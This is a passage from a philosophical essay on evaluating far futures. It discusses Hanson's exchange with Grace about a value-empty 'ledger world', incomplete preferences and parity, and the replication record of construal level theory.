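People can be unsure exactly what they value and still recognise a future that lacks it. A man who forgets in July what he went to the shop for can still be sure it wasn't a snow shovel. Similarly, Grace can go through the things she might fundamentally care about, such as happiness, friendship, discovery or being liked, and find that the ledger world has none of them, without knowing which matters most. Hanson makes the same kind of judgement when he says that a vast uniformity would disappoint him, although he has never made a choice anything like that one.

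Hanson then asked Grace to suppose that a wish for respect and status roughly explained her own behaviour. He asked whether she would be horrified at herself, and whether she was already living in the hell she wanted the future to avoid. She replied that someone enjoying an experience is different from a process that experiences nothing, even if an observer could model both as trying to make a number go up.

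Grace's reply depends entirely on experience, and Hanson pressed her on it. He described two agents that behave similarly. One has experiences, rates them and does whatever brings the highest-rated ones. The other looks at its own behaviour, computes a number and does whatever makes that number biggest. If that difference is what matters, he said, people could get what Grace wants very easily by adding an "experience" module to every AI. Grace wasn't sure that anyone could add conscious joy so easily. Her doubt is reasonable, since nobody knows how to build such a module or check that it works.

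Hanson also suggested that people already turn themselves into a kind of zombie at work, where they hide their feelings because their colleagues prefer it. But an office worker who hides his boredom still feels it. The example does show that workplaces reward people for how they behave, largely regardless of what they feel, which gives Grace more reason to worry about a future shaped by competition.

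If Hanson is right about where experience occurs, requiring a future to contain experience may rule out very little. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* introduces an interview in which Hanson explains why he thinks Hanania's computer has subjective experiences. If an ordinary computer has them, whatever updates the ledger probably does too, so the ledger world would contain experience. To rule out that world, Grace would have to ask for enjoyment, and perhaps a good deal of it, rather than for any experience, which seems closer to what she meant.

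People could also apply the test wrongly. Aaronson reminded Hanson that Alan Turing made something close to a moral plea in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence: by what right do people treat a machine differently if it is indistinguishable from beings they already regard as conscious? Someone who judges a world by whether its inhabitants have experiences might condemn a world full of machines that feel, or welcome an actual ledger world because its machines talk convincingly about their joys.

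Even if we knew exactly who feels what, looking at experience would settle only some comparisons. Most people would see nothing good in a world without experience, although Nebel, who would preserve even unseen planets, might disagree. But a world of endless agony is full of experience, and so is the mind Yudkowsky describes, which replays its best moment for ever. The crews have rich and contented experiences, and they pass Grace's test, but that doesn't settle whether their world is better or worse than one with families and songs.

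### Having no preference

Completeness, in decision theory, is the axiom that a person can compare any two options. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory much like the standard one but without this axiom. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, because it describes real people badly and is hard to accept even as an ideal.

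Having no preference between two things is different from thinking them equally good. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, gives the example of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Each is better in some ways, and someone might be unable to say that either is better overall. If the two careers were exactly equal for her, a slightly higher salary for accountants should make accounting better. Yet she may still be unable to choose, in which case the careers weren't equal. Rabinowicz sets out the same argument for any two very different things. Chang concludes that such things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

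Some philosophers who reject a fourth relation say that the two careers can't be compared at all. Others say that one is better or that they are equal, but the chooser doesn't know which. Chang points out that the second group assumes that one of the three usual relations must hold, which she denies.

The same check works for futures. Suppose someone can't choose between the crews' world and a familiar one, and then imagines that the familiar one also has a cure for hay fever. If she had thought the two worlds exactly equal, this small improvement should make her prefer the familiar one, so if she still can't choose, she didn't think they were equal.

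If she is merely ignorant, learning enough about childhood in a crew should eventually let her rank the two worlds, but if they are on a par, she could learn everything and still be free to favour either. The crews' world is so unfamiliar that ignorance probably explains a large part of her difficulty.

### Three readings of one person's values

Dubra, Maacheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, show how to describe someone with gaps in her preferences. Under the usual conditions, a set of scoring functions can represent what she wants, where a complete set of preferences would need only one function. She ranks A at least as high as B only if

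u(A) ≥ u(B) for every function u in the set

Suppose three readings of the woman's values each fit all her choices and considered beliefs. On the broad reading, she values complex, skilled activity that people enjoy, whatever form it takes. On the middle reading, the activity also has to resemble human art and friendship. On the narrow reading, she values music and families much as she knows them. The scores are invented.

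| World | Broad reading | Middle reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strange but lively world | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Familiar world | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The ledger world ranks last on every reading, so she can oppose it firmly. The other two worlds rank differently on different readings, so she has no preference between them. Improving the familiar world by 5 points doesn't change that, because the strange one still scores higher on the broad reading, by 90 to 55. It is coherent for her to have a definite view only where her readings agree.

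She can also have definite views about risk. She should prefer the familiar world, which scores 50, to a coin toss between the strange world and the ledger world, which scores 45, 20 or 5 depending on the reading. Even on the broad reading, the gamble beats the familiar world only if the strange world is more than about 56% likely (50 ÷ 90). So she can object to any plan with more than about a 44% chance of ending in the ledger world, without deciding whether she would like the strange one.

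Averaging the readings doesn't settle the ranking, because the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the strange world gets about 47 and the familiar world wins. If the broad reading gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the strange world gets 57.5 and wins. She couldn't tell from her choices which reading was right, so she can't use those choices to set the weights either.

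Gaps do create one danger. She has no preference between the familiar world and the strange one, so she might agree to swap the first for the second. She might then swap the strange world for a slightly spoiled familiar one that scores 45 on every reading, since she has no preference there either, and end up with something worse on all three readings than what she started with. To avoid this, she has to remember what she has given up and refuse anything that is worse on every reading. That seems a modest demand, though it makes her choices depend partly on her past ones.

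A more serious problem is deciding which readings belong in the set. If one reading gave points for growing totals, the ledger world would no longer score zero on every reading, and with enough points Grace's objection would no longer be firm. Hanson comes close to proposing such a reading of Grace when asking about status, and her behaviour alone can't rule it out. She rules it out because she has imagined the ledger world and found nothing in it that she wants. The method therefore still relies on judgements about imaginary worlds.

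### Whether distant values are mostly talk

Hanson was suspicious of such judgements long before he talked to Grace. His blog post *Beware Far Values* relies on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people picture distant things more abstractly than near ones. He argues that people thinking abstractly give more weight to basic values and less to practical constraints. People seem to strike roughly the right balance in everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch. He sees no good reason for values to matter more in distant choices, so he concludes that people greatly overweight them there.

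He thinks the results are worst when nearly everyone shares the value. Everybody agrees that medicine, education and defence are important, so societies buy too much of all three. Futurists agree that democracy is good, so they are too confident that nice futures will be democratic. People know how many details affect whether they will enjoy a new task at work, he says, and far more affect whether they would like a particular distant future. In a follow-up, *You Don’t Rule The World*, he adds that people discussing whole nations or long periods would rather talk about values than practical facts.

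Readers of Hanson's post objected to the comparison with everyday choices. People hit the snooze button, take bribes and get drunk the night before exams, so they often neglect their values when a choice is near. Someone who signs up in advance to save part of each pay packet may be wiser than the same person on payday. Another reader pointed out that practical constraints are much harder to predict for the distant future than for the near future, while people know their basic values about equally well for both, so it makes sense to rely more on values when thinking about the distant future. This argument justifies giving values more weight, but it doesn't justify the confidence that Hanson complains about.

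His warning also fits awkwardly with his later argument that people's vague optimism about the future gives way to fear once they hear the details. If abstract thinking is unreliable, we should distrust the optimism and give the fear more weight. Hanson could fairly answer that a page of description is still far too little to go on, but that would be an equally good reason to distrust someone who read the page and liked what it described.

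The most direct evidence for his charge comes from Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, in *When values matter*. They found that people's values predicted their intentions for the distant future better than their intentions for the near future. Feasibility considerations predicted intentions for the nearer situations. According to *Manipulating the odds*, the researchers measured participants' values and then had them read eleven short stories, each about an action that fitted one of those values. The finding supports the idea that people plan idealistically when the date is far off, but it doesn't show that the idealistic plans are the mistaken ones.

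One study found that people make more extreme moral judgements about distant acts than near ones. But in four later experiments, reported in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) found more extreme judgements when people were thinking concretely.

The theory's basic claim, that distance makes thinking more abstract, has also done badly in recent tests. Much of the research uses a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each everyday action. Locking a door, for instance, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house", and the second counts as more abstract. In a 1998 experiment with 32 people, those who imagined doing these things next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than those who imagined doing them tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract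 answers than one from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, ran a similar experiment with 485 students and published their analysis plan in advance. Students who thought about a day one year away chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, and those who thought about the next day chose 12.6. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which means that a random student from the first group would choose more abstract descriptions than a random student from the second about 58% of the time.

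*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people. The difference between tomorrow and next year shrank to 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, someone thinking about next year would give a more abstract description than someone thinking about tomorrow about 52% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Distance in space and low probability had no clear effect. People described the actions of someone unlike themselves less abstractly, the reverse of what the theory predicts, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much nicer the abstract descriptions sound. An earlier project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

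In defence of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticises the 78-laboratory project for inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance. It also reports an effect of distance in time in both a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the small result, because the estimate was still 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues left out everyone who had failed a comprehension check. The complaints about materials are harder to dismiss. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, argues against treating the result as a simple success or failure. Distance in time may well have a small effect on abstraction, but the effect now looks much too small to explain how people talk about the far future.

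These experiments have limited bearing on Hanson's charge. Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, but not how abstract thinking affects their judgements. The experiments also asked about "next year", which is much nearer than five hundred years from now. People may form quick and overconfident opinions about distant futures for the simpler reason that nobody will ever hold them to those opinions.

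Someone who suspects her view of the crews is idle talk can follow Hanson's advice and fill in the details. She might ask who gets up when a crew child has a nightmare, what happens to a child nobody likes, and whether a woman of 170 still sees anyone who knew her at 20. If her opinion changes with every answer, she should treat it as tentative. Grace's opinion of the ledger world can't change this way, because there is nothing in that world to ask about except the number.
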